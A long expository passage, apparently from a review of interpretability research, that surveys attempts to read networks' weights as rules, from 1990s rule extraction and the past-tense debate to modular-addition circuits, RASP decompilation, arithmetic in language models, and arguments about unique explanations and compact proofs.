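The symmetric matrix $Q$ comes directly from the weights. Its eigenvectors $e_i$ are at right angles to one another and contribute separately to the output, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ sets the size and sign of each contribution. XOR, for instance, needs only one bilinear neuron, $(x_1 - x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. Its $Q$ has a single eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, along $(1, -1)$, which corresponds to the rule "the inputs differ". Multiplying one weight vector by 10 and dividing the other by 10 changes the weights but not $Q$. Any two bilinear layers that compute the same function have the same $Q$ for each output.

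In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 corresponded to its top stroke and its lower curve. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, and keeping only a few per digit barely affected accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also used the weights alone to design patterns that made the network misclassify images.

Language models are harder to interpret this way because the method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, which require data. In a six-layer model, they found a feature that promotes words like "good" when the current token is a negation and the context would otherwise favour a negative word. They could see from the weights that the feature needs both conditions, like a logical AND. They chose this example by hand, but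 across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate the strength of most active features fairly well. Eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, so they cannot match a set of overlapping features one for one.

Bilinear layers have much smaller drawbacks than sparse weights. Pearce and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, their loss was only slightly higher than that of standard gated layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings and proposes a modified activation function to close the gap. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that also use bilinear attention and perform about as well as ordinary ones. However, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that deployed models use gated layers,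 so anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch.

### From readable models to ordinary ones

A readable model is useful for testing interpretability methods, because their results can be compared with the model's known parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with sparse activations rather than sparse weights. Only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a time, and most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. Transcoders recovered the neurons' output directions better than sparse autoencoders did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47.

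They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's role was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated patterns. This shows that compressing readable neurons can produce polysemantic ones, but not that ordinary training does the same, since the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one.

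Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has directions that correspond to these channels, but it might compute them by different steps.

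Researchers may be able to make an existing model sparser instead of training a new one. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training models of up to 7 billion parameters until they used only about 0.4% of their attention connections, with no loss of performance on the original training objective. These connections are between positions in the text, though, and the weights remain dense.

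For large models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take much less work than explaining everything a large model does. But the sparse model would learn from a narrow range of text, and a rule can fit such a range perfectly and still be wrong, as Drori's pronoun circuits show.

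## Rules and programs recovered from trained networks

The question of whether a network that behaves as if it follows a rule actually contains one is older than transformers. It first became a public dispute over the past tense of English verbs.

### The past-tense debate

Children learning English often say "came", then "comed", then "came" again. The usual explanation was that they discover a rule, "add -ed", and overuse it until they learn the exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a network that went through similar stages without being given a rule. It had 460 input units connected directly to 460 output units by 211,600 weights. Each unit stood for a property of three neighbouring sounds, so a verb was represented by a pattern over many units.

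Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce the past tense of English verbs. They began with 10 very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Soon after, the network began to favour forms like "comed" for irregular verbs it had already learned, but it later returned to the correct forms. It could produce the past tense of many regular verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that behaviour can follow a rule closely even if no rule is stored anywhere.

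Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism*. They pointed out that the network failed on about a third of the 72 new regular verbs it was tested on, and that it produced "membled" for "mail". The rule "add -ed" works for any verb, whatever it sounds like, but the network linked sounds to sounds and so depended on a new verb's resemblance to familiar ones. Because it received only a verb's sound, it also had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense. They argued that the burst of errors came from a sudden change in the training list, and that children's vocabulary shows no such change.

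These failures were found in one simple network, and Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, found that a modern network overcame most of them. The dispute is still useful because it separates the question of whether a network's behaviour follows the rule on unfamiliar inputs from the question of whether some part of its weights carries out the rule. In 1988 nobody had a good way to check the second.

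### Rule extraction in the 1990s

Over the next decade, computer scientists developed automatic methods for turning trained networks into rules. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) distinguishes "decompositional" methods, which work from the weights, from "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as a black box and imitate its outputs.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) converted expert-written rules, which could be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network with large weights for the stated conditions and small weights elsewhere. They trained the network to correct it, then extracted the corrected rules from its weights. They assumed that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that each can be read as a yes-or-no rule. They also assumed that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged, so that the experts'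 names for the units still apply.

The obvious way to read such a unit is to list every set of inputs that is sure to turn it on. Suppose unit A has weights of 2 from B, C and D and −2 from E, and turns on when the sum exceeds 3. The search finds four rules:

- B and C and D
- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E

The number of sets to check doubles with every extra input. Even with limits on the search, this approach gave about 300 rules for each of two molecular biology problems. Listing the rules separately also makes it hard to see that all four amount to "at least 3 of the four conditions B, C, D and not E", which Towell and Shavlik call an M-of-N rule. A single "5 of these 10" rule replaces 252 separate ones.

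Their method looks for M-of-N rules directly:

1. Group the weights into each unit that have similar values.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that never affect whether the unit turns on.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write one rule for each unit, and simplify it where possible.

For example, take a unit with weights of 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 0.2 and 0.3 that turns on when its input sum exceeds 11. The three large weights average 6.1. The two small weights add at most 0.5, which is not enough to raise a sum of 6.1 above 11, so the method drops them. The resulting rule is that the unit turns on when at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are on.

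According to Towell and Shavlik, the rules came close to the networks' accuracy on new examples and did at least as well as rules from methods that revise the experts' rules directly. The result is encouraging, but the networks were unusually easy to read because they had started out as rules. Towell and Shavlik also retrained the biases, so the final rules describe a slightly altered network. They warn that small weights left out of the rules can together cause errors, and that only an exact copy of a unit would prevent them.

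TREPAN, a method by Craven and Shavlik, imitates the network's outputs instead. According to *X-TREPAN* (2015), it builds a decision tree, a series of tests on the input that ends in an answer. At each step, it extends the branch where doing so most improves the tree's match with the network. If too few training examples reach a branch, it generates new inputs and labels them with the network's outputs.

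This works for almost any model because it needs no access to the weights, but for the same reason it cannot explain them. For example, TREPAN could not use the four binary inputs to distinguish the XOR network that counts from the one that compares its inputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) quotes a definition of rule extraction that asks only for a comprehensible description close to the network's predictions. A description can meet that definition even if the network works in a completely different way.

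### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer that learned, with no rule built in, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it soon memorised, but it failed on the rest. It became nearly perfect on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

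The network turns each number into an angle, much like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two standard identities:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

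$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a logit that is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Sums that pass 113 need no special treatment, because going once around the circle leads back to the same angle.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because a wrong answer close to the right one on some of the circles is far from it on others.

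Nanda and colleagues checked this account at every stage of the network:

| Part of the network | What the formula predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Sines and cosines at a few frequencies | Only 6 of 56 frequencies have a significant size, and later parts use 5 of them |
| MLP neurons | Products of sines and cosines at one frequency | For 433 of 512 neurons, one frequency explains over 85% of the variance |
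| Weights from neurons to logits | Two directions per frequency, ten in all | Ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its norm |
| Logits | A weighted sum of five cosines | The sum explains 95% of the variance |

Ablation also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, above the 4.73 nats that uniform guessing would give.

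Few trained networks come this close to a rule set. A formula with five frequencies and a weight for each replaces about 227,000 parameters and covers every possible input, including the 70% of pairs that were not in the training data. It remains unclear how the network performs the multiplication that the identities require, since a ReLU neuron does not multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed that quadratic formulas approximate most of the neurons well, but Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that Nanda's team could not isolate the multiplication.

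The network also shows that outputs can be a poor guide to what a network has learned during training. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, its loss on unseen pairs stayed high, but removing the five frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more. This means it was already relying more on the formula and less on memorised answers. Its outputs on new pairs improved only later, as training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

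### The clock and the pizza

Another network can learn the same task with a different rule. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method above the "clock". They trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and found that some used another method, the "pizza".

A pizza network also places the two numbers it is adding on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. An ordinary clock face shows how this helps. Measured clockwise from 12, the number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint lies inside the circle at 15 degrees. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is also at 15 degrees, while the midpoint of 7 and 6 is directly opposite, at 195 degrees. All three pairs add up to 1 on a clock, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on this same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the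 network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. The area around each line forms a pair of opposite slices, which gives the pizza network its name.

The weakness of this method is that opposite numbers meet in the centre. On a clock face, 1 + 7 should give 8 and 2 + 8 should give 10, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. The formulas for the logits reflect this:

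$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles at different frequencies can compensate for this, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with attention fixed to be uniform, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and three circles did so for 91.4%. For each of the three, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

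Zhong and colleagues found that changing a network's width and attention strength could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. As with XOR, the task and the accuracy are not enough to determine which rule a network uses, but here the two formulas predict different logits.

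Clocks and pizzas can count as the same rule or as different rules, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together single out one. This shared description is useful for comparing networks, but predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong still requires knowing whether it was a clock or a pizza. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what that interpretation is.

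The circles also appear outside transformers that process text. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator trained to produce a picture of the answer.

### Rewriting transformers as programs

Decoding the modular addition network took a lot of manual work. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of this process for other small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation scores pairs of positions, as the query-key circuit does. An "aggregate" operation averages information from the selected positions, and an element-wise operation corresponds to an MLP.

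Huang and colleagues first translate the whole network into their own version of RASP. They prove that the translation can be exact if fixed linear maps can replace the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream. The program's variables stand for things like "which token is here" or "how often each token has occurred", so it does not depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes. The program can be very long because every path through the network needs its own variable. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616 lines.

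They then remove as many lines as they can and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple standard operations, such as "the key equals the query". A program counts as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, it matches the network's predictions at every position that training scored. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, both the 56 lines and the 16 million shrank to three: average the tokens, use the averages as scores, and output the result.

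The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is almost as short. Every position first stores the symbol before it. To continue the copy, the network finds the position whose stored symbol matches the one it has just written, and outputs the symbol at that position. For example, after writing C in a copy of "CAT", it outputs A, because the position containing A has stored C. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in language models and named them induction heads.

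Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It computes three fractions of the text so far: the share that is opening brackets, the share that is closing brackets, and the share that is the marker that begins the text. The marker appears exactly once, so its share serves as a unit of measurement. The program allows another opening bracket if the surplus of opening over closing brackets is less than four units. It allows a closing bracket if there is any surplus, and the end of the text if there is none.

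All the networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens to see which had learned a solution that works at any length.

| Type of task | Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Short program found for these | Short program found for the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
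| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

The pattern fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. It also partly answers Pinker and Prince's question, since in these cases generalisation to unfamiliar inputs usually goes together with a short rule that one can extract from the weights.

Part of the contrast comes from the test, though. A program had to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so it had to reproduce any errors the network made on long inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, they found programs for some of the networks that failed on long inputs. They found none for others, even though those networks performed well at the training lengths.

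The programs also vary in how readable they are. The sorting program contains an operation that matched nothing in the library of standard operations, so Huang and colleagues had to work out its role from examples. They found two different programs for copying strings in which pairs of symbols never repeat, one using an MLP and the other only attention. Agreement of 90% can leave one input in ten unexplained. Each network also learned only one artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program but may contain short programs for particular tasks.

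### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a small set of attention heads and most of the MLP layers preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for each arithmetic operation.

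Most of these neurons work like small rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether an operand is even, or to the remainder after some division. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. As a made-up example, suppose four neurons promote the following results for 226 − 68:

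| Condition on the result | Numbers from 140 to 180 that meet this and all earlier conditions |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 | 158, 178 |
| Between 140 and 165 | 158 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match if the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover, so many matches are imperfect. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts that type should affect fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, while accuracy on other prompts fell less. The remaining neurons could often still produce the answer, as one would expect if several heuristics support each answer.

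The rules also help slightly to explain the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than those it got right, but the heuristics added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. Knowing which rules apply is therefore not enough to predict an error, because the outcome depends on how strongly each neuron fires and how much it promotes each number.

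### Arithmetic on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and came to a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by a point on a generalised helix, made up of a straight line and four circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100$$

The circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ represents whether the number is even. For 47 + 38, the last digits 7 and 8 combine to 5 on the $T = 10$ circle, and the sum falls at 85 on the $T = 100$ circle. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the $T = 100$ circle, so the circles with smaller $T$ help to separate 85 from 84 and 86.

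To test whether the model uses this helix, they ran it on a sum with a different first number, then replaced the activation for that number with the one from the original sum. This raised the logit of the original answer. They repeated the test with the nearest point on the fitted helix in place of the real activation, and with the same number of principal components, which do not assume any shape. The largest rises for GPT-J were:

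| Task | Original activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect for addition and 95% for subtraction, but it does worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks. The model apparently represents something else about numbers that matters for those tasks.

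In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock method, but they could not determine how the layers build the new helix from the original two. They also fitted formulas with the four periods to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. With these formulas, the model achieved roughly 75% of the performance it had with the neurons' real values.

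The helix and the bag of heuristics are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could use one part of the ten-step circle, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could use the line and the largest circle. Both studies would then describe the same neurons, one by the numbers that activate them and the other by the geometry of their inputs. The studies differ on whether the model first forms a representation of the sum that many later neurons share. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results support a shared representation for addition, since the helix for the sum alone accounts for much of what the last position contributes. Multiplication and division lack comparable evidence, and the heuristics are the better description of them so far.

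Neither account gives a rule that could replace the model. GPT-J gets 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong, and ordinary addition rules predict none of these errors. Both studies also ran their main interventions only on prompts that the model answers correctly. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and treat each of the numbers tested as a single token. Models that split numbers into digits need some additional way to combine the digits.

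### Rules for attention heads

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, wrote rules for a language model's attention heads without choosing a task first. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and looked for rules that predict when its latents are active. They describe three kinds:

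- A skip-gram rule activates a latent when one thing follows another at any distance, as in "a Canadian city … speaks", which promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the latent, as in "Montreal … speaks".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, as with one latent that is more active when "games" appears several times.

The first kind resembles the "keep … in mind" rules that Elhage and colleagues read from a one-layer model, but its conditions are latents instead of single tokens. A rule's strength again comes from the head's QK and OV circuits. Each latent has too many possible pairs to list, so Friedman and colleagues shortlisted 10,000 and ranked them by this strength or by their estimated effect on a small sample of text.

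One study found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of latents well. Accuracy was lower in later layers, which also needed more rules. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 passages that activated a latent most from 100 that did not activate it at all. They did not have to predict how active the latent was or classify passages that activated it weakly.

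Absence rules are easy to miss for anyone who looks only at the passages that activate a latent most, because those passages are the least likely to contain whatever suppresses it. One latent in the first layer seems to respond to the end of a web address, with the rule "://" … "com", but it is much less active if the address contains "twitter".

A made-up example shows how one word can have this effect. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and adds 1 to the latent per unit of attention, while eight other tokens have scores of 0 and add nothing. The softmax gives "://" 48% of the attention, so the latent receives 0.48. Now add "twitter", with a score of 3 and a contribution of −0.5 per unit of attention. The share of "://" falls to 21% and "twitter" gets 57%. The total drops to −0.07, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the latent is off even though the skip-gram pattern is still present.

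Friedman and colleagues give several figures for the share of latents with such a distractor, from over a quarter to a majority. In ordinary text, only 5–25% of the passages with a given skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor. To check that distractors have a causal effect, the researchers inserted them into passages one to four times, and the latents became less active with each addition.

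These rules are closer to ordinary if-then statements than anything else recovered from a language model's weights, but they do not act independently. The softmax divides a fixed amount of attention, so each rule's effect depends on every other rule that applies to the same passage. The conditions also become harder to state after the first layer, where each one corresponds to a token. In later layers, a condition is the output of earlier rules, so its description in terms of tokens grows with each layer and is incomplete without rules for the MLPs in between.

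## Arguments for and against calling a parameter set a rule set

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammar books. The books' rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up speaking alike. Both sets of rules fit every boy's speech because both describe it correctly, just as a law of physics fits the motion of a falling stone without guiding it. But each set guides only the boys who learned it, because rules guide behavior only when they help cause it.

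Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state. Quine accepted that this was possible but asked what would count as evidence for it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, asking people which sentences sound right cannot show which grammar they use. The evidence would have to come from something else they do, such as which changes to a sentence they accept. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered this criticism, but King disagrees.

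As with Chomsky's speakers, asking a language model which rule it follows is not a reliable test. Méloux and colleagues note in their paper on dead salmons that models' explanations of their own answers often do not match the computation. But researchers can change one of a network's internal states and see what happens, which Quine could not do with schoolboys.

Take the XOR network that counts its inputs, and add a third hidden neuron that is active only when both inputs are off, with an output weight of −1. If any output above 0.5 means "on", the network still computes XOR. Two rules fit it:

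- At least one input is on, and not both.
- The inputs are neither both on nor both off.

The network has a neuron for every condition in both rules, so matching neurons to conditions does not settle which one it uses. Changing the neurons does:

| Change | First rule predicts | Second rule predicts | Network gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the "at least one" neuron on input (0, 1) | off | on | off |
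| Switch off the "both off" neuron on input (0, 0) | off | on | off |

This suggests that a rule guides a network if the rule's conditions correspond to internal states and changing those states changes the output as the rule predicts.

Whether a network's activations correspond to a rule's steps depends on which mappings between them are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any mapping is allowed, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. The rough reason is that if a layer's activations still differ for every input, a complicated enough map can identify the input and compute the rule's steps itself, even though the explanation attributes that computation to the network.

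Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps. This assumes that networks encode information linearly, which can be too strict. For instance, a linear map recovers two sparse features badly if they share one dimension. So the standard is usable only with a limit on the map's complexity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set that limit.

### Many explanations of one network

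Even with strict limits, several rules may pass the same tests. The argument from this to the conclusion that weights are not a rule set has three premises:

1. A rule set must be the only good reading of the weights, or close to it.
2. The usual tests accept many incompatible readings of the same network.
3. Better tests would not narrow them down.

There is good evidence for the second premise in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They searched all its possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that agreed with the activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit on average.

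They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that, when changed, behaved like the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching steps to neurons. The median number of labelled circuits, each a possible explanation of the network, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

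These totals exaggerate the number of different rules. A circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra neuron count as two, as does one algorithm placed in two sets of neurons. But two different algorithms also passed a causal test, which is a real problem. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve it, because simplicity could not single one out either.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar in large models. It proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. Forty connections already have about a trillion subsets. If the model's top answer scores clearly above the alternatives, the small differences between these circuits' outputs do not change the answer.

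Experiments on language models have given more mixed results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons that mattered for answering questions. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their values with ones from other inputs, even for the same neurons.

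### Treating equivalent readings as one

The third premise is the weakest. In the XOR example above, two changes to the neurons were enough to eliminate one rule. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. In the dead salmons paper, they add that the remedy depends on why many explanations fit. If the data are too weak to distinguish between them, restricting what counts as an explanation helps. If the network really has several pathways that can each produce the answer, researchers need more targeted interventions.

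The other reply is that many of the readings may not conflict. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C" again, and must continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the model does not use separate mechanisms for the two. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

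As a check, the researchers trained small transformers that did use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This makes the result more convincing, but the tests could not detect specialisation inside a single attention head or MLP.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two readings count as the same.

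Sun and Toneva propose a general definition in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested an approximate version on networks built from six known programs for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43 in similarity, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01. Equivalence seems to come in degrees, which fits the earlier finding that "clock" and "pizza" networks can count as following one rule or two. Comparing real language models with this method first requires a circuit for the task, so any mistakes in that circuit carry over into the comparison.

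One can also reject the first premise. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two rule sets agree about every input and every change to the weights that anyone wants to make, having both seems to do no harm. If they disagree about the effect of some change, making that change would test them. This reply seems right to the extent that such tests are practical, but in a large model they often are not.

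### How short is short enough?

A rule set should also be much shorter than the weights it describes. The minimum description length principle makes this exact by counting the bits needed for the rules together with the bits needed to correct their errors:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{rules}) + L(\text{data given the rules})$$

Suppose a network answers yes or no for each number from 0 to 1,023. It answers yes to even numbers and no to odd ones, with 12 exceptions. Naming an exception takes 10 bits, because there are $2^{10}$ numbers. With made-up lengths for the rules, the options might be:

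| Description | Rule (bits) | Answers or exceptions to list (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every answer | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| "Yes if even", with 12 exceptions | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| A longer rule, with 8 exceptions | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The longer rule is more accurate, but it costs 70 bits to save 40. The principle therefore prefers the simple rule with more exceptions.

An explanation's length depends on what the reader already knows. "Take the remainder after dividing by 113" is short only for someone who understands division. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore define an explanation's length relative to a background theory. They distinguish this length from two other measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

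Bushnaq and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders search for short descriptions of activations, while their own method searches for short descriptions of the weights needed on each input. People want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard the length of the weights' description as only a stand-in for this.

The argument from length against rule sets is contestable, because a long description can still be readable. A telephone directory is long, but each entry is clear and easy to look up. Much of what a language model stores is probably like this, since arbitrary facts cannot be compressed. A short description can also be unreadable, as a compressed file of the weights would be. Length is a better test for the general parts of a model, such as grammar or arithmetic, where a long list suggests that whoever wrote it missed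 a general rule.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

If someone understands how a network works, they should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

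In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. If the numbers are 10, 8, 8 and 8, the 10 gets about 80% of the attention.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Wherever a strategy does not use an explanation of some part, it must assume that this part behaves in the most damaging way possible. Four of them show the pattern:

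| Proof strategy | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group together numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without using which quantities barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

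The last column estimates how many numbers one would still have to measure to know the model's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. More understanding made proofs shorter, and the last two rows show that it can also make the guarantee stronger at about the same length. But the shortest proofs lost much of the accuracy because the explanation was only approximately true.

The matrix that determines attention between numbers is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. The main obstacle was the remainder. Replacing the whole matrix with the simple pattern causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that make it up, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became worthless. The actual errors mostly don't combine this way. The researchers suspect that there is often no short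 explanation of why they don't, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

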